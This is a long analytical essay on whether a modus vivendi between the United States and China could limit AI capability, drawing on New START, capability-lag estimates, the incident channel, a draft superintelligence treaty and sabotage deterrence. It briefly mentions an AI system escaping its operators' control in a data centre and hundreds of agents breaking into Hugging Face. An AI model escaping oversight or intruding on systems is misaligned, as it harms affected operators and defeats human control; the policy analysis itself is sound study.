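New START limited each side to 1,550 nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia was already below the limits on those two measures, so only the United States had to cut. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) reports that the US Senate still approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, and that both sides met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

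The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, let both sides modernise their weapons. A side that thought a new kind of weapon was emerging could raise the matter in a joint commission. Article XIV set a ten-year term, extendable by up to five years, and allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. It contained no provision for suspension.

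The two governments extended the treaty in February 2021. By then the pandemic had halted inspections, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would still respect the numerical limits. Putin said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In September 2025 he offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

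The next day Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, gave his government's reasons in a speech reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). The main one was China, which he said was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He argued that China had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal. He also complained that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and new systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and accused Russia of repeatedly violating arms agreements.

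If DiNanno was right about China, the power shift that mattered came from outside the treaty. China's arsenal had roughly tripled since 2020, while the two parties' deployed forces were still subject to the same limits. Rawls's example of a treaty between two states leaves out this possibility. But DiNanno was defending a decision his government had already made, and Trump had said a month earlier that he would make a deal with Russia without China. The war in Ukraine had also damaged the treaty well before it expired. China's buildup probably made a replacement harder to negotiate, but it doesn't show that a two-party treaty was impossible.

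The limits have partly held since the treaty expired. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would respect them as long as the United States did. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported no talks on a successor but no sign that the United States had exceeded the old limits. Either side could exceed them fairly quickly. Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads to missiles it has already deployed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States could also load warheads from its reserve.

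This informal restraint is close to a pure balance-of-power agreement, since each side holds back as long as the other does, and neither can inspect the other's missiles. Six months is too short to show that it will last.

In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable for the dialogue.

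### Limits on strength and rules against accidents

The ABM Treaty and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, both signed in May 1972, make the fairest comparison because they were alike in so many other ways. A limit on weapons becomes a burden to a state that could now pull ahead, or that faces a new enemy outside the treaty. North Korean missiles gave the United States a reason to leave the ABM Treaty, but they didn't change whether American and Russian ships should avoid collisions.

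Similarly, when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to notify the United States of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Those notices help prevent either side from mistaking a test for an attack, and they are useful whichever side has more missiles.

But rules against accidents may last mainly because a government can follow them for decades without giving up anything it wants. The ABM Treaty was arguably the greater achievement, because it restricted something both sides cared about and still lasted thirty years, including a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

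There are exceptions in both directions. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limited American and British warships on the Great Lakes, is still in force between the United States and Canada, although American power has grown enormously since then. In 1998 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. A government that thinks its rival has more to fear from an accident may withhold cooperation as a punishment.

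Four chosen cases cannot establish how often either kind of agreement fails. If the kind of agreement made no difference and exactly one of the four survived, the survivor would still be the Incidents at Sea Agreement one time in four. The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest, because historians already knew how these agreements had turned out when they became standard examples.

The cases count against a simple version of Rawls's prediction, in which a state breaks its agreement as soon as its strength allows. Japan and the United States both left by giving the notice their treaties required, and New START ended on the date set in its text, although Russia had stopped carrying out much of it. None of the three agreements ended solely because the parties' relative strength changed.

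AI capability may change faster than military capability did under any of the four agreements. A battleship took years to build, and New START gave its parties seven years to reach its limits. When Japan gave two years' notice of withdrawal, the other naval powers had time to negotiate a replacement and plan new ships. If one state can double its lead over a rival in a year, their relative strength could change several times during a two-year notice period, and a state that expected to win might not wait for the period to end.

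This history gives A and B a reason to put the cap and the incident warnings in separate agreements, so that the warnings can continue if the cap fails. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 is already separate from any limit on capability. But while both sides witness a collision at sea, an AI system might escape its operators' control inside one of A's data centres, and B would then depend on A to admit what had happened.

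## How fast the balance of AI capability is moving

AI systems improve much faster than battleships did, but the balance of power doesn't always change quickly when the technology does. The instability objection depends on how the gap between A and B changes, and on how much power a gap of a given size gives the side that is ahead. Almost all the available measurements compare the United States with China.

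### The speed of the frontier

The research organisation Epoch AI combines AI models' results on more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only about 6 points a year.

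The top position also changes hands often. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, but no later model led for more than 98 days. Some of the changes were smaller than the margin of error, so the real periods of leadership were probably somewhat longer.

American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in May 2026 the best Chinese model was still about 8 points behind. The lead passed between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it never left the United States. If each company were a state, those changes would be alarming for anyone who wanted to build a pact on the balance between them.

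### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI measures how far China is behind the United States by taking the best Chinese score on each day and finding how long ago the best American model was within one point of it. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was never shorter than four months.

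Most later estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison is a rough guide to China's position. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, including one from October on GLM-5.2's successor.

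| What the researchers compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| General capability, open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Cyber tasks, open-weight and closed models (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning, open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
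| Cyber tasks, open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first two rows use different methods, so the drop from seven months to four doesn't show that China caught up. In the 2026 estimate, an open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI earlier put the open-weight lag at three months for the period up to October 2025, so by that comparison the lag has grown slightly.

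AISI's result is better evidence of narrowing, since AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities and says the result doesn't show whether future open-weight models will match the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

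The gap may already have stopped narrowing. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the two organisations use different tests. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, former US official Chris McGuire cited a joint American and British assessment that put Kimi K3, a more capable Chinese model than GLM-5.2, about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Its developer, Moonshot, claimed that it was comparable to the best American models.

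Press reports differ widely on how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance shortfall of Chinese models fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the best Chinese model that autumn scored 47 on an index of AI performance and the best American model scored 65, a shortfall of 28 per cent.

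Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are. Suppose a leading model scores 60 per cent on a test and its rival scores 45. A year later they score 96 and 93. The rival's shortfall, as a share of the leader's score, has dropped from 25 per cent to about 3, but the leader had almost no questions left on which to show further progress. The index that Tom's Hardware used had recently added harder tests, which may partly explain its much larger figure. A lag measured in months is less sensitive to this problem, and most estimates since 2025 fall between three and ten months.

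### Chips, copying and export controls

The gap between American and Chinese AI is surprisingly small given the difference in computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to 1, and Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts it at about 10 to 1. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute thinks Chinese companies close about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

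ChinaTalk's writer suspects that they gain even more by following close behind. They can buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price, and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. Ideas can also spread without theft. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The lag may have been fairly steady because a leader that pulls further ahead gives its rivals more to copy.

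Changes in computing power alone would shift the balance rather slowly. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, halving the American advantage would shorten the lead by only a little over three months. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reported in November that Chinese researchers expected their country to spend about $220 billion on AI this year, against $840 billion in the United States. Counting only capital spending by large technology firms, China would spend an eighth as much.

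Policy could move the balance faster. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. In autumn 2026, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals, according to Tom's Hardware, and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek was trying to switch to Huawei chips. American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects copiers to find ways round them.

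Tom's Hardware estimates that together these measures could increase the lag to nine months, and ChinaTalk estimates 13 or 14 months if China could not follow the United States at all. A could therefore nearly double its lead over B without making any discovery. This power shift would be deliberate, and B would probably see it coming. Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, also treats the size of the lead in 2028 as dependent on policy. In one of its two scenarios, China might overtake the United States with the help of American computing power.

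Copying also affects how a cap would change the balance. A ChinaTalk article argues that if American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from. Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, A could slow down without immediately falling behind, even if B did not formally agree to do the same.

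### AI systems that do AI research

The steady gap might not last once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. AI research is largely software work, and AI systems are already good at writing software. In June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) warned that AI-enabled research engineering could soon speed up development. It also noted a claim by the Chinese company MiniMax that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. The claim is weak evidence because MiniMax has an interest in impressing customers, but it suggests that both countries could benefit from automated research.

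A state with many times more chips than its rival could run many more automated researchers. It could also keep its best systems inside its own laboratories, leaving its rival less to copy. But automated research would need AI agents that can do software work on their own, and ChinaTalk's writer thinks this is where China has copied most and is closest to the United States.

The one recent acceleration in AI progress did not leave China further behind. Epoch AI finds that progress at the frontier sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. China's lag peaked at 14 months that May and has been shorter since. But other companies could imitate reasoning models once they knew the new method worked, whereas automated research might produce many small improvements that a company keeps secret.

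A lag measured in months can also hide a large change in the capability gap. At 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. Suppose automated research doubles A's pace to 28 points a year while B continues at 14. After a year, A would be about 22 points ahead. Epoch's method measures how long ago A was at B's present level, so the measured lag would grow only from 7 months to 9.5. But at its own pace, B would need 19 months to reach A's present level, up from 7.

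Nobody knows whether automated research will have an effect of that size. A RAND study, summarised by Jack Clark in *Import AI 473*, concludes that the path to superintelligence is so uncertain that the United States should keep its options open. Even so, B's leaders may act early if they think A is close to automating its research.

### How much power a lead confers

The United States has been ahead of China in AI since at least 2023, but its lead of six or seven months has not been a decisive advantage so far, and it still has to bargain with China. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, McGuire told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. He also thought that the modest results of the two countries' September summit might be close to the most their relationship would allow.

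The gap between the best closed models and freely available ones may still be useful for defence. AISI describes it as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the closed models can fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become freely available. But B can still hurt A with a model that is months behind the best. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

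Power also depends on how widely a state uses the AI systems it has. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese models were several months or more behind, but he also described national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government. The Chinese military has also long sought to use AI. A state that uses last year's systems throughout its factories and command posts might gain more than a rival that uses its best model mainly to write software.

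A short lead would matter much more if it included a breakthrough that changed what states can do to each other. If A could find and exploit weaknesses in B's military networks faster than B could repair them, seven months might be long enough to do lasting damage. Current tests cannot establish whether a model could defeat a well-guarded network, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

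Governments have not settled how large a lead they need either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a researcher on Chinese AI describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to her to imply that a larger lead is always better. This resembles the search for absolute security that Kissinger warned about. If A cannot name a lead that would satisfy it, B has little reason to think that accepting its present position will bring peace.

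### What rivals cannot measure

A and B could adjust their pact more easily if they agreed on how far apart their AI capabilities were, but the available tests do not measure this reliably. Good tests quickly become too easy. On Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, which leaves little room to distinguish better systems. Estimates of time horizons, meaning the length of task that an AI system can complete, have a similar ceiling, because once systems can do the longest tasks in the set, researchers cannot tell how much longer a task they could complete.

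Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, because American companies often use their best models internally for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones. Both points suggest the real American lead is longer than it looks. An official in A who knew about a secret model and an official in B who read only the public rankings could reasonably disagree about who had more to gain from breaking the pact.

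New models also arrive in bursts. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that two rivals rarely have models with the same score, so an estimate of the gap can change depending on which older model is used for comparison. A single release can also make the gap seem to close suddenly. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement about its ability to match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, later judged that GLM-5.2 had lower cyber capabilities than Opus 4.8. A government that reacted to the first reports might have broken a pact because it wrongly believed the gap had closed.

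Finally, these measurements compare companies rather than the states that would sign a pact. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China can warn each other about AI incidents, each must require its own companies to report them. If a government has to ask a company what its best model can do, it does not fully control the capability attributed to its country in the rankings. It could gain or lose power by changing its relationship with that company, without any change in benchmark scores.

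### A fast race with a fairly steady gap

From 2023 to November 2026, the frontier advanced quickly and American companies often overtook one another, but the balance between the United States and China changed much less. China's lag in months has fluctuated without a clear trend since 2025, and no Chinese model has taken the lead. The public data show no reversal like the one in the bargaining example, where A's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.3. This makes a pact between A and B more plausible than the speed of AI progress alone would suggest.

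If the balance shifts soon, a longer American lead seems more likely than a Chinese lead, because tighter chip controls, defences against copying and automated research would all tend to favour the side with more computing power. The state that was already behind would then have the motive for preventive action. B might have accepted a seven-month lag to secure a pact, but it would have to decide how to respond to a 14-month lag before it knew whether A's lead would keep growing.

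## Proposed and existing AI agreements, and how they deal with a change in relative strength

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had announced no joint limit on how capable their AI systems may become. Researchers have proposed several ways to reach such a limit. No government has tried any of them, so claims about how they would work are untested.

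### The incident channel and the dialogue

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but their published accounts differed. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", and said the two sides had agreed to use the term super intelligence. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet in November, and did not mention a new term.

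President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, rather than in the usual sense of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The two governments have not published a list of the events that each side must report. A disagreement over that list would matter more than one over a name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, one of the specialists who spoke to VOA, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate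 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This was the kind of incident Triolo described, but it may not have caused the serious harm Chan had in mind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, gave more detail about the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

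The channel requires little of either side, which should help it survive a change in relative strength. If A's lead over B doubled from seven months to fourteen, both would still want to know whether a strange intrusion was an accident. But A's incidents would then involve systems that B had never seen, and B would learn something about them from each warning. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. That protection becomes harder as the gap widens.

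B could also stop answering to punish A for something else, as China did when it cancelled maritime safety talks in 2022. Those talks have since resumed, and a working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An interruption therefore need not end such an arrangement, although two years would be a long gap in AI. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for starting early. Neither government appears to have announced any use of the AI channel.

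### An unwritten understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The declaration that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin on the same day, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, none of which concerns AI.

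The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but much less specific. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no particular limits on military systems. The two leaders may have agreed on exactly what Bessent described and preferred not to write it down, but for now his word is the only evidence for the military part.

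President Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, which makes it vaguer. It could mean that a commander approves a campaign once, or that someone confirms every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

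This understanding looks more vulnerable to a power shift than the incident channel. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Suppose A's systems become so fast that B's officers expect to lose any exchange in which they stop to deliberate. B could keep a human in the process but give that person only three seconds to press a button. A would find this very hard to detect, because a missile launched after careful thought looks the same as one launched without any.

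Both governments have made clear that none of this suspends their rivalry. The US Treasury secretary said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

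The links between issues that Keohane describes can either strengthen or weaken cooperation here. Trade worth tens of billions of dollars gives China a reason not to let the AI talks collapse, but a quarrel over chips could also end the cooperation both sides want on incidents. The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as they were in charge "we'll never have a problem", which gives little assurance beyond the two years that Trump has left in office.

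Officials below Trump and Xi have been trying to build an arrangement that depends less on the two leaders personally. The two militaries held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and are working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but The Korea Times reports slow progress and disagreement within the American administration. Trump and Xi may discuss the matter again soon. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

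### A halt enforced by inspectors

The draft treaty on superintelligence cited earlier goes much further. It comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from uncontrolled AI. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would train no AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed. They would keep any cluster of advanced chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s at declared sites that inspectors could monitor. They would also ban research that might lead to superintelligence by other routes.

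B would join because the halt stops A from pulling further away. A gives up more, because it would probably have won the race, so it would need a strong belief that winning could be fatal. The current American government doesn't hold that belief. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. A leader who thinks this way will treat a trailing state's support for a halt as evidence against it.

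The two governments would also have to agree on who runs the inspections. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

If they overcame all this, A's lead in trained systems could not easily double while the treaty held, because neither side could train anything larger. But the speed at which each would race ahead if the treaty ended could change. Sixteen H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 of them would need about seven hours, and could match GPT-4's training in about six days.

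If A kept large data centres running for permitted uses and then expelled the inspectors, B would know at once but would have less than a week before A had trained a system twenty times over the limit. Building something beyond today's best systems would take longer, giving B weeks or months of warning. If A could keep only 1,000 working chips, the same GPT-4-sized run would take about nineteen months. Limiting the number of usable chips therefore protects the weaker side more than a promise about how a large stock will be used.

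The draft is stricter about withdrawal than the arms treaties were. A member may withdraw on a year's notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must spend that year helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to build the banned systems, so in effect it has to disarm before it leaves. A state that wanted to leave because it had become strong would have good reason to ignore this clause.

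Enforcement has a similar gap. Members could respond to a violation with economic pressure, then sabotage, and finally military force. These measures might well stop a small country with one secret data centre. But if A is the violator, the coalition has lost one of its two leading members, and B has to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. The treaty therefore still relies on deterrence between its two strongest signatories.

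### What inspectors could and could not see

Verification of AI limits usually starts with the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and check where they end up. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a town and give off a lot of heat. Inside them, inspectors could compare the operators' records with what the chips had done, or rerun a sample of the computations. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could reveal projects that left no physical trace.

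These methods work best against a large training run on chips that have already been counted. They work less well against chips smuggled before the counting began, a run split between many small sites, or a data centre whose permitted work resembles forbidden work. Each side will also worry about what inspectors learn, because a detailed plan of A's largest data centre would be useful both for verifying the pact and for attacking the building.

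Better methods are a harder problem, because a new method can exist only as an idea in one researcher's head. If improvements halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after four years a run within the limit could achieve what would have taken sixteen times as much computing power at the start. The draft would lower the thresholds over time and ban the research that makes them obsolete. Inspectors would then have to establish that thousands of engineers were not working out better methods, and it is difficult to see how they could be confident of that.

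An inspection regime could also work perfectly and still miss a change in the balance of power, because inspectors check whether A and B are keeping the rules. If A gains on B through better data or by using permitted systems throughout its army, inspectors would have no violation to report. To notice the change in time, the two sides would have to measure each other's capabilities as well as compliance, perhaps by running the same confidential tests on their best systems. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be a small step towards that, though sharing methods is much easier than sharing results.

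### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that rivals need to agree on a halt first. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no major power would let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it. The threatened state would first try to spy on the project and secretly sabotage its training, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none will try to dominate the others. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

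Alexandr Wang, who helped devise the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted by VOA, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If leaders on both sides came to agree with him, they would have a reason for restraint that did not depend on being able to sabotage each other's AI projects.

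Under MAIM, A and B each hold back because the other can wreck its project. Neither needs to trust the other or sign a document. The arrangement appeals to the trailing state because it can veto the leader's plans without catching up. The leader gains less, but it may accept the arrangement because the alternative is an attack, or because it also wants a veto over secret projects in B.

Critics question almost every step. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two RAND colleagues were among the first to doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Two governments could sincerely disagree by a year about when an ordinary AI project became a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Sabotage may also fail, or only delay a project that has copies of its work elsewhere. And B has to find the project in time, which is hard if the decisive step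 is a better training method rather than a larger data center.

It is unclear how a doubling of the gap would affect MAIM. As an invented example, suppose that B would lose 2 units to retaliation if it attacked A's data centres, and 10 units if A gained a decisive advantage. B thinks that A has a 30 per cent chance of gaining that advantage and that an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of 1.5 units (0.3 × 0.5 × 10), less than the 2 units B would lose to retaliation, so B tolerates A's project. If A's lead doubles and B raises its estimate of A's chance to 60 per cent, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 3 units, so B attacks.

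But A's better systems might also help it defend its data centres. If they cut an attack's chance of success to 30 per cent, the attack would be worth 1.8 and B would do nothing. A would then have nothing to fear from B's threat and could finish its project. A's lead can therefore provoke an attack or make the threat empty, depending on whether B's alarm grows faster than A's defences. If B sees that it will soon be unable to sabotage A, it has a reason to do so now, and MAIM would give it a standing plan for preventive war.

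Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to make the standoff safer, such as building data centres away from cities and making clear which actions would bring which response. These measures would reduce the damage from a miscalculation, but they don't give B a way to keep its threat effective as A improves, which stability under a power shift would require.

### Whether a standoff of this kind is a modus vivendi

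Horton does not count a peace that rests on serious direct threats as a modus vivendi, and a threat to bomb a data centre is clearly serious and direct. This may rule out MAIM as a modus vivendi, depending on whether the two sides have accepted any arrangement.

If A and B have never discussed limits and hold back only because they fear each other, they have a standoff rather than an agreement. Horton requires the parties to accept an arrangement, and A and B have none to accept.

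Suppose instead that A and B negotiate a cap on training, open their data centres to inspectors, and agree that either may disable a training run that breaks the cap. Both wanted the cap because they fear losing control of AI, so the threat of sabotage helps enforce an agreement they had other reasons to make. This could reasonably count as a modus vivendi in Horton's sense, although he might consider it one of the grey areas he acknowledges. In Rawls's narrower sense, it is a modus vivendi only to the extent that self-interest alone sustains it.

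Once A's defences can stop B from carrying out its threat, only A's threat remains, and the pact becomes the kind of domination that Horton excludes. So a pact that depends on sabotage is most likely to stop qualifying as a modus vivendi just when it can no longer restrain the leader.

### Racing as a shared mistake

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises. The usual argument for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this same premise gives reasons to think winning the race would be a disaster. A rival that expected the winner to gain such an advantage would have a strong motive to attack before the race was over. Both sides would also cut corners on safety and so be more likely to lose control of what they built. And if a democracy did win, its institutions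 might not survive the concentration of power it had created.

A and B may therefore face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman think they do. In a trust dilemma, each state would most like both to refrain, and races only if it suspects that the other will. Suppose each state gets 4 if both refrain, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it refrains while its rival races. A then does better by refraining if it thinks B is more likely than not to refrain. Inspections can achieve much more here than in a prisoner's dilemma. They don't have to make cheating unprofitable, because neither side wants to cheat a partner it trusts.

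This argument depends on the leader continuing to believe that racing alone is worse than a joint halt. Suppose the leader, A, values a joint halt at 4, a superintelligence that it controls at 10, and a catastrophe at minus 10. If A thinks it has an even chance of success, racing is worth 0, and it prefers the halt. If its lead doubles, it may think it now has time to do the safety work properly and still finish first. Once it puts its chance of success above 70 per cent, racing is worth more than 4, and A is back in a prisoner's dilemma. A confident briefing from the project's lead engineers could be enough to raise A's estimate that far, even if the estimate is wrong.

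The trailing state, B, would still like a joint halt, probably more than before, but it has less reason to believe that A wants one. B cannot find out by counting chips, because the change is in A's opinion of its own engineers. The verification that makes a trust dilemma manageable would let B detect A's new training run, but not the change of mind that came before it.

The American officials quoted above don't seem to think they are in a trust dilemma. In September 2026 Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). He accepted the premise about decisive advantage and concluded that the United States must win. Katzke and Futerman would reply that this reasoning is dangerous because Chinese leaders can apply it to American success.

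### Restraint by the leader, and restraint by both

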